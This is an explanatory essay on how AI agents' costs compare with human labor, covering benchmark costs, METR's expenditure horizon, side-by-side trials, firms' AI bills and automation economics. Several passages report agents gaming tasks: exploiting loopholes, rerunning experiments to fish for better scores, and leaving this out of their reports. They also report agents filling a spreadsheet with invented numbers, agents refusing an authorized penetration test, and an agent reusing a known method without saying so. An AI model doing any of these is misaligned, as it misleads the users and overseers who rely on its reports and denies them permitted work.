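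In December 2024, an early version of o3 scored 88 percent on the ARC Prize Foundation's visual puzzles at an estimated $4,500 per puzzle. A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5 percent at $11.64 per puzzle, nearly 400 times cheaper. GPT-6.2 Astra's cheaper results on Agents' Last Exam suggest that the cost of agents' work on longer jobs is falling too.

The price of the best available result has often risen. GPT-5's computing bill per GDPval task was about eleven times GPT-4o's, and the Center for AI Safety had to raise its spending cap on the Remote Labor Index for Claude Fable 5. The tasks in each benchmark stayed the same, so longer tasks can't explain these increases. Buyers paid more, or were prepared to, because more computing produced better work.

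Woodruff expects this to continue and doesn't see it as a problem. Newer models gain more from extra computing, and companies that now pay 3 percent of the human cost could pay much more. They might even pay above the human price for work that is faster or better. Such spending would make any given ability available sooner, so the first systems to match human experts at a job could cost more than the experts, with affordable versions arriving later.

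How much later depends on how fast prices fall:

waiting time in years = log(first cost ratio ÷ target cost ratio) ÷ log(yearly fall in price)

o3's cost ratio of 2.9 is probably too high, which makes it a pessimistic starting point. If the price of the same ability fell 9-fold a year, the agent would cost as much as a person after about six months and a tenth as much after a year and a half. If the price fell 50-fold a year, the agent would reach those levels after a little over three months and about ten months.

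The cost ratio for the newest model on its hardest tasks can be a poor early warning of substitution, because it can stay flat or rise while tasks that the previous year's best model could barely do become almost free. Detecting that drop in cost requires pricing the same tasks, to the same standard, with each new model.

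## AI research problems: the budget at which people become better value

Much AI research has no fixed end point, unlike the software tasks in METR's time-horizon tests, which end when the program works. Someone who makes a training method 2 percent faster can keep looking for another 2 percent, and the search may get more expensive each time.

The cost of AI research matters for the version of takeoff in which AI builds better AI. If agents made more progress than researchers on every budget, a company could move its research spending to agents. Few people work on frontier AI research, so the change might barely show up in wages.

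Some companies say their AI already does part of this work. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Anthropic says that Claude can handle incremental research and that people make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction, though no system can yet design its own successor without help. Statements like these don't include a price, but in July 2026 METR proposed a way to calculate one.

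### Two curves instead of one ratio

METR's expenditure horizon compares the progress that people and an agent make with the same amount of money. It needs two curves, one for the agent's score after spending x dollars and one for people's. The score can be any continuous measure, such as the percentage by which a program gets faster. In a later note, METR defines the horizon as:

expenditure horizon = the largest x at which the agent's score is at least as high as the human score

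Suppose researchers charge $2,500 for each 1 percent of speedup, however much they have already found. An agent finds its first improvements cheaply but must spend four times as much to double its speedup, so its percentage speedup is 0.02 × √(dollars spent).

| Total speedup | Agent's cost | Researchers' cost | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $100 | $500 | 0.2 |
| 0.5% | $625 | $1,250 | 0.5 |
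| 1% | $2,500 | $2,500 | 1.0 |
| 2% | $10,000 | $5,000 | 2.0 |

This agent can cost a fifth as much as the researchers or twice as much, depending on the speedup the buyer wants, so no single cost ratio describes it. Its expenditure horizon is $2,500.

A sensible buyer would stop using the agent well before that, because going from 0.5 to 1 percent costs $1,875 with the agent and only $1,250 with researchers. METR therefore also describes a "cost saving," the most a buyer can save by starting with the agent and switching to people at the best moment. Here that moment comes after the buyer has spent $625 on work that researchers would have charged $1,250 for, so the saving is $625. METR considers the cost saving a somewhat better measure of an agent's economic value, but finds the horizon easier to explain and estimate.

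Switching from an agent to people works only if people can continue from the agent's result at their usual price. METR justifies this assumption by comparing research to picking apples, with agents able to reach only the low branches. The comparison also explains why running the agent twice doesn't double the gain, since the first run has already picked the apples within reach. If the comparison is right, earlier work by agents leaves less for the next agent to find, but earlier work by people doesn't change how agents compare with people.

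If agents stopped falling behind at large budgets, the curves would never cross and the horizon would have no finite value. METR notes that if this happened throughout frontier AI research, it would meet many definitions of automated AI research, including those in several companies' safety policies. To compare costs after that point, METR suggests going back to a ratio at a fixed score.

The horizon could grow suddenly on the way there. If an agent's speedup is proportional to its budget raised to the power a, doubling its speedup at every budget multiplies the horizon by 2^(1/(1−a)). That is a factor of 4 when a is 0.5, as in the table, but 16 when a is 0.75 and about 1,000 when a is 0.9. METR warns that the measure is unstable when the two curves have similar slopes, which is when an early warning of takeoff would be most useful.

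### What people charge for 1 percent

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Contributors have cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. The model is tiny by commercial standards, but some ideas from the contest have spread, including Muon, a now widely used method for adjusting a model's weights during training.

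To estimate the cost of human progress, METR asked two of the most productive contributors how long they had spent on six of their records. They reported a total of 142 hours for a combined speedup of 9.8 percent, or about 14 hours per 1 percent. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the hours behind each record from its code and discussion, which gave 10 hours per 1 percent. The model's estimates were too low for the six records with reported hours, so METR multiplied all of its estimates by 1.58 to get about 16 hours per 1 percent. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500.

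The correction depends on six records, and METR's uncertainty range for it implies a price from about $1,600 to $3,900. The true figure could be higher still, because one contributor spent roughly 500 more hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas. Spread over that person's 18 records, this adds 28 hours to each, more than the 24 hours the two contributors reported for an average record.

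METR also left out what people spent on GPUs, the chips used for experiments, but this matters less. The two contributors each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on them across all their records, and their combined spending was less than a tenth of what their time was worth at METR's wage. They mostly tested ideas on a single chip, and one said the bottleneck was ideas.

As the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half, the price of a 1 percent improvement stayed about the same. METR found this surprising and doubts that it would hold over a wider range. In the contest's early months, when contributors were mostly importing known techniques, a 1 percent improvement had cost only about $200.

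### Six agents with $10,000 each

METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve on record 78, which trained in 85.56 seconds. The budget covered tokens and 32 GPUs, and each run lasted up to five days. Training times vary by chance, so METR reran each claimed improvement more than 40 times. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared on re-testing, so their horizons were $0. The other four had horizons of $600 to $3,300.

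The table shows the two best models. The cost ratios assume that each run spent its full $10,000.

| | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Speedup after re-testing | about 1.5% | about 1% |
| Price of that speedup from people | $3,750 | $2,500 |
| Expenditure horizon | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| Cost ratio for the whole run | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| Share of the speedup judged mergeable | 60% | 50% |
| Cost ratio for the mergeable part | 4.4 | 8.0 |

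The contest's maintainer judged about 70 percent of the two models' ideas good enough to merge into the shared code, but those ideas accounted for less than 70 percent of the speedup. The maintainer's favorite was GPT-5.5's faster way of loading training data, which the model found by timing each step of its runs. Other ideas were shortcuts, such as ending training at the first check that reached the target. The maintainer described the agents' changes as mostly "fiddling with knobs." METR's headline horizons include every gain that survived re-testing. Counting only gains from the mergeable ideas would limit the horizons to about $2,250 for Opus 4.8 and $1,250 for GPT-5.5.

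A horizon of $3,300 would pay for about 22 hours of a researcher's time, whereas METR estimates that people have put 1,650 hours into the speedrun. METR concludes that agents working alone have so far had little effect on it. But the best horizon rose from nothing to thousands of dollars within a year of August 2025, when GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 came out.

### What moves the horizon

Experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs. METR attributes this to its own setup, which encouraged waste by giving the agents all 32 GPUs continuously. A less wasteful setup would greatly lower the cost ratio but barely change the horizon. Opus 4.8 stopped at about 1.5 percent, so its horizon couldn't have exceeded $3,750 even if the run had been nearly free. The cost saving depends more on the price of the run. Reaching 1.5 percent for $1,000 would save $2,750.

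The horizon can therefore miss a large fall in the price of agents, because when their progress flattens out it rises mainly if they find more improvements. The assumed price of human work has a much larger effect:

| Human price of 1 percent | Horizon, Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold increase in the human price raises the horizon 120-fold for Opus 4.8 and 59-fold for GPT-5.5. The same increase would lower the ratio of AI cost to human cost exactly tenfold. METR argues that the measure is still useful for ranking models, although the ranking reverses at the lowest human price.

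The starting point, record 78, also matters. An earlier note by METR (2026) counted four recent records credited to AI agents, and record 78 included at least one of them, so some of the easier improvements may already have been made. METR tried starting from a much older record, but discarded those runs because the models knew about later improvements. Training models on the contest itself could also distort the results, and OpenAI and Anthropic haven't said whether they do this. METR is inconsistent about the direction of this error, expecting the horizon to be too short in one passage and the agent's progress to look too good in another.

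METR also measured only agents working alone. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* calls this perhaps the biggest limitation, since researchers normally use AI as a tool. A researcher who uses an agent for routine tuning might beat both curves, although AI assistance made people less productive in an earlier METR trial.

### Newer models

METR doesn't appear to have published a horizon for Claude Fable 5 or any later model. The closest substitute is Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026), which covers 153 runs by 18 models on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of seconds. The agents started at 3,290 steps and had no internet access. The best human result was 2,600 steps.

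Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps, which closed 82 percent of the gap. Claude Opus 5 closed 54 percent, Opus 4.8 39 percent, GPT-5.6 Sol 36 percent and GPT-5.5 8 percent. These are the best of several runs, and two runs of the same model typically finished about 54 steps apart after a day. Still, Fable 5 closed about twice as much of the gap as Opus 4.8, which had the longest horizon in METR's study.

Fable 5's progress slowed the way METR assumes in its curves. It cut 280 steps in the first 24 hours and 284 in the following week or so. None of the models found a fundamentally new method, and the successful ingredients all resembled published ones. The better models experimented more carefully, repeating borderline tests and retrying ideas that had failed under an earlier recipe.

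Prime Intellect didn't report costs, but we can estimate them roughly. Fable 5's best run used eight GPUs for 8.7 days, or about 1,670 GPU-hours. At an assumed $3 an hour, that is $5,000, not counting tokens or the other runs. It cut the number of steps by 17 percent. At METR's price of $2,500 per percent, people would have charged $43,000 and the cost ratio would be about 0.12. At the $200 price of importing known techniques, people would have charged $3,400 and the ratio would be about 1.5. The $200 price may be the fairer comparison, because the ideas were already in the literature.

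*Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* compares three models on a similar contest in image recognition. Fable 5 also ranks first there, both for speed and for exploiting loopholes in the task.

### Inventing a method

Speedruns have a clear score and give quick feedback. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test that is closer to a whole research project. Agents had to invent a technique for post-training, the stage that refines a model after it has learned from large amounts of text. Epoch AI compared the results with SDPO, a recent method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper. Each got 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access, and the experiments cost thousands of dollars.

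Sol achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but its method slowed training, and at equal training time it achieved 15 percent. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Fable 5 had closed 82 percent of the gap in Prime Intellect's speedrun, so an agent's success at tuning a known recipe is weak evidence of whether it can come up with a new one.

Epoch AI's test gives no cost ratio because nobody priced the human research. If SDPO took one researcher 500 hours, it would have cost $75,000 at METR's wage. Fifteen percent of that is about $11,000, which may be more than Sol's run cost. But this comparison would make Sol look like better value than it was, because its gain seems to have come from copying older methods, which a researcher could also have done cheaply.

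Both models also inflated their results by rerunning nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints." Its final report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of the agents' research carefully, which adds a review cost like the one for office documents.

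Newer models did better, but their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without saying so. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. Neither matched the original, so implementing a known idea was still difficult for them.

The cost of checking depends on the research problem. On the NanoGPT speedrun, 40 repeat runs take about an hour on one eight-GPU machine. For a new way of training a frontier model, METR notes that the results may not be clear until a company has spent millions of dollars on computing. That cost would be the same whether a person or an agent had the idea, and it could easily exceed the cost of either one's work.

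## Side-by-side trials and what firms pay in practice

METR and Prime Intellect compared agents with research that people had already finished, so the cost of the human work could only be estimated. In a few other studies, researchers hired people for a job, ran agents on the same job and recorded what each cost. By 2026, some companies' AI bills were large enough to compare with their payrolls.

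### Freelancers and agents on 16 tasks

For *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, a team from Carnegie Mellon University and Stanford hired 48 freelancers on Upwork, three for each of 16 tasks, and recorded their screens, keystrokes and mouse clicks. The tasks covered data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design, and included checking attendance records, predicting stock prices and designing a logo. The team estimates that these five skills cover 72 percent of the daily work in 287 American occupations that rely on computers.

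Four agents tried the same tasks: OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, Manus, and the open-source OpenHands running on either GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4. A program scored all the work against the same checkpoints.

These freelancers charged the $24.79 average fee mentioned earlier, and OpenHands cost $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude. The team didn't price the two commercial agents. On tasks that both people and agents completed, the agents took 88.3 percent less time.

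But the agents' success rates were 32.5 to 49.5 percent lower than the freelancers'. If OpenHands with Claude succeeded half as often as a person, its computing cost per successful task would be about 0.19 times the person's, instead of 0.10. It would still be much cheaper than the person, provided that somebody can find the failures.

The agents made their failures hard to find. In one task they had to copy figures from scanned bills into a spreadsheet, and an agent that couldn't read the images filled the cells with plausible numbers without mentioning it. Another agent struggled to extract figures from the company reports in its folder, so it used reports it found on the web instead. Both results could look fine at a glance. Somebody would have to check the spreadsheet against the bills to catch the invented numbers, which might take nearly as long as copying the figures.

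The scoring program also didn't measure some of what the freelancers delivered. Two of the three freelancers who built a company landing page made it work on phones and tablets as well as laptops, while every agent's version suited only laptops. The freelancers also formatted their work more carefully. Clients pay for such extras, so the freelancers' work and the agents' weren't quite equal even when both passed.

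The team also tried dividing a task between a person and an agent. Manus had failed a data analysis task because it got stuck finding the files. When a person gathered the files first, the agent did the analysis correctly, and the job went 68.7 percent faster than when the person worked alone. If that means 68.7 percent less time, the labor would cost about $8 at the average fee. With a couple of dollars of computing, the cost ratio would be around 0.4. This is only one example, but comparing all-human with all-AI work leaves out this option.

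The freelancers could use any tools they liked, and about a quarter of their recorded work involved AI. Most of those who used AI gave it single steps, such as suggesting design ideas, and worked 24.3 percent faster than people without it. The others had AI do the whole task and were 17.7 percent slower, largely because they had to check and debug the results. The slowdown may come from about three people, since roughly 12 of the 48 freelancers used AI and a quarter of those handed over the whole task. Less skilled workers were more likely to do so, which could explain part of the difference.

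### Ten security testers and an agent

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, compared people and agents on a single, much larger job, a penetration test (an authorized search for weaknesses) of a university network of about 8,000 machines. They paid ten professionals $2,000 each and asked each for at least ten hours' work. They ran their own agent, ARTEMIS, and six existing agents on the same network, and scored each finding on its severity and technical difficulty.

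The paper's abstract reports that ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals, and that certain versions cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. But the version that came second used a mixture of models and cost $59 an hour.

| | ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | ARTEMIS with several models | Average of the ten professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall place | 7th | 2nd | |
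| Valid share of reported findings | 55% | 82% | 97% |
| Valid findings | 6 | 9 | 6.9 |
| Points | 53.2 | 95.2 | 61.2 |
| Cost per hour | $18.21 | $59.00 | $60 |
| Cost ratio per hour | 0.30 | 0.98 | |
| Cost ratio per point | 0.35 | 0.63 | |

The last row is the cost of ten hours divided by the points earned, because Lin and colleagues scored the first ten hours of each ARTEMIS run. The stronger version cost almost as much per hour as a person but found more, so it was cheaper per point. The weaker version was cheaper still, but five of its 11 reports were wrong, and someone would have had to investigate them.

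The $60 hourly rate is based on an average salary of about $125,000 a year, without benefits. The professionals in the trial received $2,000 for at least ten hours of work, or up to $200 an hour. At $200 an hour, the cost ratios per point would be 0.10 and 0.19. For a company that hires outside testers, the fee is probably more relevant than the salary.

Neither hourly price includes supervision. A member of the research team watched the agents at all times, ready to stop them, while someone from the university's IT department monitored the network. If the person watching earned $30 an hour, the cost per point relative to the $60 professional would rise to 0.92 for the weaker version and 0.95 for the stronger one. A company might have one person watch several agents, or eventually let them run unwatched, but it would first need some confidence in them.

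The choice of agent mattered as much as the price. Of the six existing agents, two refused the job, one stalled and found nothing, and the other three placed 11th, 14th and 15th. Lin and colleagues caution that real tests usually last one or two weeks, that the IT staff approved actions they would normally have blocked, and that ten people are too few for reliable statistical tests. The models date from 2025, so a newer agent would probably score higher.

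### Perplexity's estimate for its own agent

A much larger study, *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026), used records of customer requests to compare two products from the AI company Perplexity. Perplexity Search answers questions, and Perplexity Computer is an agent that carries out whole tasks. The researchers found 10,000 cases from February to May 2026 in which a user had sent nearly identical requests to both.

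A person using Search would need an estimated 269 minutes to finish the average task, compared with 36 minutes with Computer. The cost falls by 94 percent, a cost ratio of about 0.06. The saving ranges from 87 percent in travel to 96 percent in programming.

Yang and colleagues estimated how long a person might need for these tasks without timing anyone. They counted 15 minutes for each new file Computer wrote, 10 for each file edit, 5 for each command and half a minute for each click. Research steps count as zero because Search already does them. They priced the total at the average wage for the type of work. For Computer, they counted 26 minutes of running time, $4 to $10 in model costs, and an assumed 10 minutes for the user to write the request and review the result.

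This method can make a worse agent appear to save more time than a better one. If an agent writes a file, edits it six times and runs 12 commands, the estimated human time is 135 minutes. If a better agent needs only one edit and three commands for the same file, the estimate falls to 40 minutes. A cost ratio calculated this way could rise as agents improve, so it is a poor warning of takeoff.

To check the result, Yang and colleagues had a language model estimate the human time from the text of each request, without seeing what the agent did. Its estimates averaged 227 minutes and gave a cost saving of 93 percent, which suggests that the agent's wasted steps don't explain most of the saving. In programming, though, the model's estimate implies about 260 minutes instead of 596. The model was also told to assume that a skilled professional would do every step by hand, so the check can't correct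 that assumption. Among 25 users interviewed about their own tasks, the median participant who gave figures reported working about 25 times faster. Most were satisfied customers recalling how long they used to take.

Yang and colleagues tested how wrong their assumptions could be before the savings disappeared. Computer would still be cheaper on average if they had overstated the human time 16-fold, or if the user spent 260 minutes on oversight instead of 10. These margins are wide, but they changed only one assumption at a time.

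By a rough calculation, a person in the median field would have to do the work manually in 18 minutes to match the cost of using Computer. Ten of those minutes cover the user's time overseeing Computer, so the model's bill equals about eight minutes of the user's pay.

| Time for a person using Search | Oversight of Computer | Approximate cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 269 minutes | 10 minutes | 0.07 |
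| 269 minutes | 60 minutes | 0.25 |
| 67 minutes | 10 minutes | 0.27 |
| 67 minutes | 60 minutes | 1.0 |

The saving disappears if the human time is overstated fourfold and oversight takes an hour, although each error alone is well within the tested limits.

Perplexity's own data suggest that 10 minutes is too short for many tasks. In 1,000 pairs where users had sent follow-up messages to both products, they sent Computer an average of 8.4 follow-ups. Ten minutes would have to cover the first request, the follow-ups and reading all the output. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of user effort leaves out checking.

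The sensitivity tests also don't measure the quality of the work. Yang and colleagues judged quality by what users did next, such as complaining, correcting the output or asking again. They found meaningful dissatisfaction after 1.3 percent of Computer's responses and 2.9 percent of Search's. The trade publication PPC Land objects that a user who accepts a polished but flawed deliverable counts as satisfied. The spreadsheet of invented bills could have been counted as a success this way. The study also compared Computer's responses with Search's, not with finished human work. If users had to discard a fifth of Computer's results and do those tasks by hand, the cost ratio would rise from 0.06 to about 0.26.

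Three of the four researchers work for Perplexity, and the study covers only that company's products, as PPC Land also points out. The figures may still be right, but Perplexity sells the agent and has a large stake in the assumptions the researchers chose. The users were mostly enthusiasts and paying subscribers, and the results cover only requests that people had also sent to Search.

Some of the saving may also come from work that users would never have paid a person to do. They used Computer for tasks outside their main occupation 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for Search.

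### Paying per result

Some sellers of customer service software charge for each query that their AI resolves. Intercom, for example, launched its Fin agent in 2023 at 99 cents per resolved conversation. Such a fee is close to a market price for an accepted result, because the seller pays for the computing used in failed attempts.

Comparing the fee with the average cost of a human reply can still mislead. Suppose a company receives 1,000 queries, which cost an average of $6 each when employees answer them. An AI resolves half of them for $1 each, and employees handle the rest. The fee is a sixth of the average human cost, but the company now spends $500 on the AI and $3,000 on employees, about 58% of the $6,000 it spent before.

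The saving is smaller if the AI resolves the easy half of the queries. If an easy query costs $3 and a hard one $9 when an employee handles it, the company spends $500 on the AI and $4,500 on employees, which is 0.83 of the $6,000 it would spend on employees alone. For the queries the AI resolves, its cost is 0.33 of an employee's, twice the one-sixth implied by the average employee cost of $6 per query.

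The contract also has to define a resolved query. If queries that customers abandon count as resolved, the company pays for some failures and may lose those customers too. The seller may set its fee low to win business, so a lower fee doesn't prove that the work has become cheaper to produce.

### When the AI bill rivals the payroll

Some employers found in 2026 that they were spending more on AI than on the people using it. In *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents Than It’d Cost Them*, Landymore (2026) cites Bryan Catanzaro, Nvidia's vice president of applied deep learning, who told Axios that for his team "the cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees." Uber's engineers had reportedly used up the company's AI budget for the year by April. Some heavy users ran up bills of more than $150,000 a month.

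The investor Tunguz (2026), in *When AI Costs More Than the Engineer*, estimates that the top 1 percent of software companies spend $89,000 a year on AI per engineer, about 40 percent of the $224,000 it costs to employ a senior engineer. The median company spends $137. Hale (2026), in *Token discipline will not emerge through developer choice alone*, reports a forecast that AI coding costs will overtake developers' salaries by 2028. Tunguz's median company would have to increase its AI spending about 1,600-fold to match the cost of a senior engineer.

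Tunguz also puts Anthropic's spending on computing at 2.3 times its payroll, but that spending includes training models and running them for customers. Catanzaro's figure may likewise include the experiments of a team that develops AI. Neither figure measures the cost of having an agent do an employee's work.

Anthropic's staff use so much Claude that it would cost more than their cash pay at the prices customers pay, according to SnipVote's *Anthropic's internal AI use, at retail prices, now exceeds its employee pay* (2026), which carries AI-written summaries of a November Business Insider report. Anthropic doesn't pay those prices, so its real cost is probably lower. The comparison also leaves out pay in shares, which can be a large part of compensation at such companies.

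Even an accurate AI bill isn't enough to calculate a cost ratio, because it doesn't show how much work the money bought. Suppose an engineer costs $224,000 a year and completes 100 software changes, or $2,240 per change. If the company then spends $89,000 on AI for that engineer, the new cost per change depends on how many changes the engineer completes with it.

| Changes per year with AI | AI cost per additional change | Cost ratio for the additional work |
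|---|---|---|
| 110 | $8,900 | 4.0 |
| 140 | $2,225 | 0.99 |
| 200 | $890 | 0.40 |

The bill is the same in every row. It could grow while the cost ratio falls, if agents become cheaper and the company responds by giving them much more work. A rising bill may also mean that employees are wasting tokens. Landymore reports that some engineers compete over how many tokens they use and that Meta partly bases performance reviews on AI use. Spending under those incentives is weak evidence that the work was worth the price.

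AI spending has not yet brought clear gains across large companies. In October 2026, EconoTimes' *Slok Says AI Token Costs Are Pressuring Margins at Some U.S. Companies* reported that Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, saw no change in revenue per employee or profit margins at 493 of the companies in the S&P 500. Both had risen at the other seven, all technology giants. If most companies still spend as little on AI as Tunguz's median company, savings on individual tasks would be too small to show up in those averages.

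Bills and fees have an advantage over benchmarks, because buyers paid real prices for work they chose to order. A company that keeps paying presumably thinks the work has value. But it rarely has a person do the same job for comparison, and it may not measure the quality of the AI's work. When Lu and colleagues surveyed 27 companies that make AI products, 17 had low confidence that model updates improved those products. Seven had no explicit criteria for judging them, and 19 left testing to developers as a side task.

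On 94 tasks that Lu and colleagues collected from companies, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code, scored 64 out of 100. The same model scored 53 in OpenAI's Codex, so a company could lose about a sixth of its agent's score by changing the software around the model.

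## Why the ratio might move before wages, and why it might not

The cost ratio might give early warning of changes in wages because the steps between the two take time. When an AI agent becomes cheaper than a company's analysts, the company first has to notice the saving, test the agent and reorganize its work. It then hires fewer analysts, which weakens the bargaining position of the ones it has, and their pay grows more slowly or falls. A statistical agency publishes the result some time later.

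### From cost to published wages

The table gives a rough delay for each step, based on judgment rather than measurement. The delays start when the cost per accepted result falls below the cost of a person, because the computing bill alone can be tiny long before an agent's work is usable.

| Step | Rough delay | What causes it |
|---|---|---|
| AI becomes cheaper, and firms switch | 6 months to 5 years | Testing, set-up, existing software, staff resistance |
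| Firms switch, and hiring slows | up to 1 year | Firms wait until they trust the agent |
| Hiring slows, and pay adjusts | 1 to 3 years | Annual pay reviews and reluctance to cut pay |
| Pay adjusts, and statistics show it | 1 month to 4 years | Survey design and publication dates |

The short delays add up to about a year and a half and the long ones to 13 years.

The first step varies most. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) studied when it would pay American firms to automate tasks with computer vision, AI that interprets images. They assume a custom system lasts five years, and a firm that has just bought one may not want to replace it early. They also expect inertia and resistance from workers. Firms may have to reorganize before the new system saves them anything.

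Hiring can respond sooner than pay. Svanberg and colleagues expect vision AI to eliminate fewer jobs than ordinary turnover does, so many firms could adjust by not replacing people who leave. Employers usually review pay once a year and rarely cut it outright, but a freelancer can lower a quote the same week.

Average pay can even rise at first when AI replaces workers. Suppose a firm employs five junior analysts at $60,000 and five senior ones at $100,000, an average of $80,000. If two juniors leave and the firm gives their work to an AI agent, average pay rises to $85,000.

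The Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey of pay by occupation adds a further delay, because each estimate pools six rounds of answers, collected twice a year. Suppose pay in one occupation dropped by 12 percent just before the May 2025 round, and the Bureau's adjustment of older answers did not account for the drop. If the six rounds had equal weight, the estimate published in May 2026 would show a fall of about 2 percent. The next three annual estimates would show falls of about 6, 10 and 12 percent, so the full drop would appear four years after it happened.

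Research based on these figures comes out even later. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a successor to the vision study, used pay data from 2024 and firm sizes from 2022.

Part of the ratio's apparent lead therefore comes from comparing it with a slow series. Monthly payroll data would remove most of the last delay, and hiring data would also remove the third. Measured against hiring, the ratio's lead might be as short as six months.

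The ratio may also not move before wages. Managers who expect agents to improve can freeze hiring before the agents are good enough, and companies that don't check the agents' work respond to the raw ratio. Either way, jobs would change before the ratio of costs per accepted result fell below 1. Interest rates could move before either. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks the 10-year real interest rate partly because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them higher rates.

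### The share of paid work with a ratio below 1

Svanberg and colleagues use a simple rule for the first step. A firm automates a task if AI can do it as well as the workers and costs less than they do. They then add up the pay for all the tasks that meet both conditions:

share worth automating = pay for tasks that AI can do more cheaply ÷ pay for all tasks in the comparison

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, use a related model for the whole economy. They rank tasks by complexity, which they suggest measuring by the amount of computing a machine needs to do the task. Both people and machines can do tasks below a threshold, and only people can do tasks above it. The threshold rises as technology improves.

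Both models track how much work has become cheaper to do with AI than with human labor, which an average cost ratio doesn't measure. Suppose an office worker's pay covers four tasks, and AI could progress in two ways.

| Task | Share of pay | Ratio today | After easy work gets 10 times cheaper | After AI improves at contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data entry | 30% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Monthly reports | 30% | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
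| Contract review | 20% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Client negotiations | 20% | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Average ratio | | 1.48 | 1.32 | 1.36 |
| Share of pay with a ratio below 1 | | 60% | 60% | 80% |

The average ratio falls further in the first case, but only the second gives the employer a reason to move another task to the AI. The share of paid work with a ratio below 1 is therefore more useful than the average.

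Once a machine can do a task at far below the cost of human labor, further price declines can have little effect, as happened with arithmetic. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, estimates that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53 percent a year from 1940 to 2012. In the 19th century, employers paid a premium for people who could add long columns of figures quickly, but they stopped well before 2012. Yet American productivity, measured as output relative to all inputs, grew by an average of only 1.3 percent a year from 1949 to 2014, with a slight downward trend. Nordhaus's explanation is that cheaper information speeds up the whole economy only if it can readily replace labor, energy and materials.

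### Set-up costs can matter more than the price of computing

Svanberg and colleagues illustrate set-up costs with a bakery that employs five bakers at $48,000 each. Checking ingredients takes about 6 percent of their time, so a camera system that did the checking would save about $14,400 a year, or $72,000 over five years.

If the system cost $1 million to build and nothing to run, the ratio would be about 14 for one bakery and 0.014 if 1,000 identical bakeries shared it. The AI's quality and computing bill would be the same in both cases.

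Svanberg and colleagues estimated these costs for 414 vision tasks across American businesses. They found that firms acting alone could profitably automate tasks that account for 23 percent of the pay for this work. Even if data and computing were free and engineering minimal, the share would be only 49 percent, because much of the work is scattered in small amounts across many firms. If one system served the whole country, the share would be 88 percent. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* calls the expense of adapting AI to each business the last-mile cost.

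They also found that system costs have to fall exponentially for the share to rise linearly. Some tasks are too small to justify even a $1,000 system, while others would justify spending more than $100 million. A tenfold fall in the ratio might therefore add only a modest amount of paid work to that share, and another tenfold fall a year later might add a similar amount.

The 2024 model assumes that a firm hands over a task completely or not at all. Li and colleagues also allow it to hand over part. Their formula can be simplified to:

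total cost = wage bill × (1 − v × r) + cost of the AI system

Here v is the share of the task that relies on vision, and r is the share of that visual work the AI does. Suppose a firm pays $100,000 a year for inspections, half of which is visual work. A $25,000 system that does 80 percent of the visual work saves $40,000 in labor. A system accurate enough to do all of it saves $50,000 but costs $80,000, because the last improvements in accuracy are the most expensive.

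The firm buys the first system and keeps its inspectors for the rest. The cost ratio is 0.63 for the work the first system replaces and 1.6 for full automation. A study that priced only full automation would miss this substitution.

Li and colleagues estimate that individual firms would profit from automating 10.8 percent of visual work, measured by pay, and only 2.4 percent would be full automation. The total would rise to 96.7 percent if firms in the same narrow industry group shared systems, and to 99.6 percent, nearly all of it full automation, if the whole economy shared one system. Even then, the work would account for less than 4 percent of all American pay.

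The later study counts only the visual part of each task as replaceable and estimates the cost of accuracy differently, so the drop from 23 to 10.8 percent doesn't mean that AI got worse. Both studies find that much more work becomes worth automating when firms share a system, and in the 2024 study sharing had a larger effect than making data and computing free.

These figures are an imperfect guide to today's agents because both studies rely on surveys about vision tasks, and Li and colleagues ran theirs in late 2023. General-purpose language models need much less training for each task, and millions of customers already share them, which brings them closer to the economy-wide case. But each firm still has to set the agent up for its own work. If a software company packaged that set-up for every business of one type, such as dental offices, the ratio could drop below 1 for a large block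 of paid work at once, with no change in the price per token.

### Computing costs as a ceiling on pay

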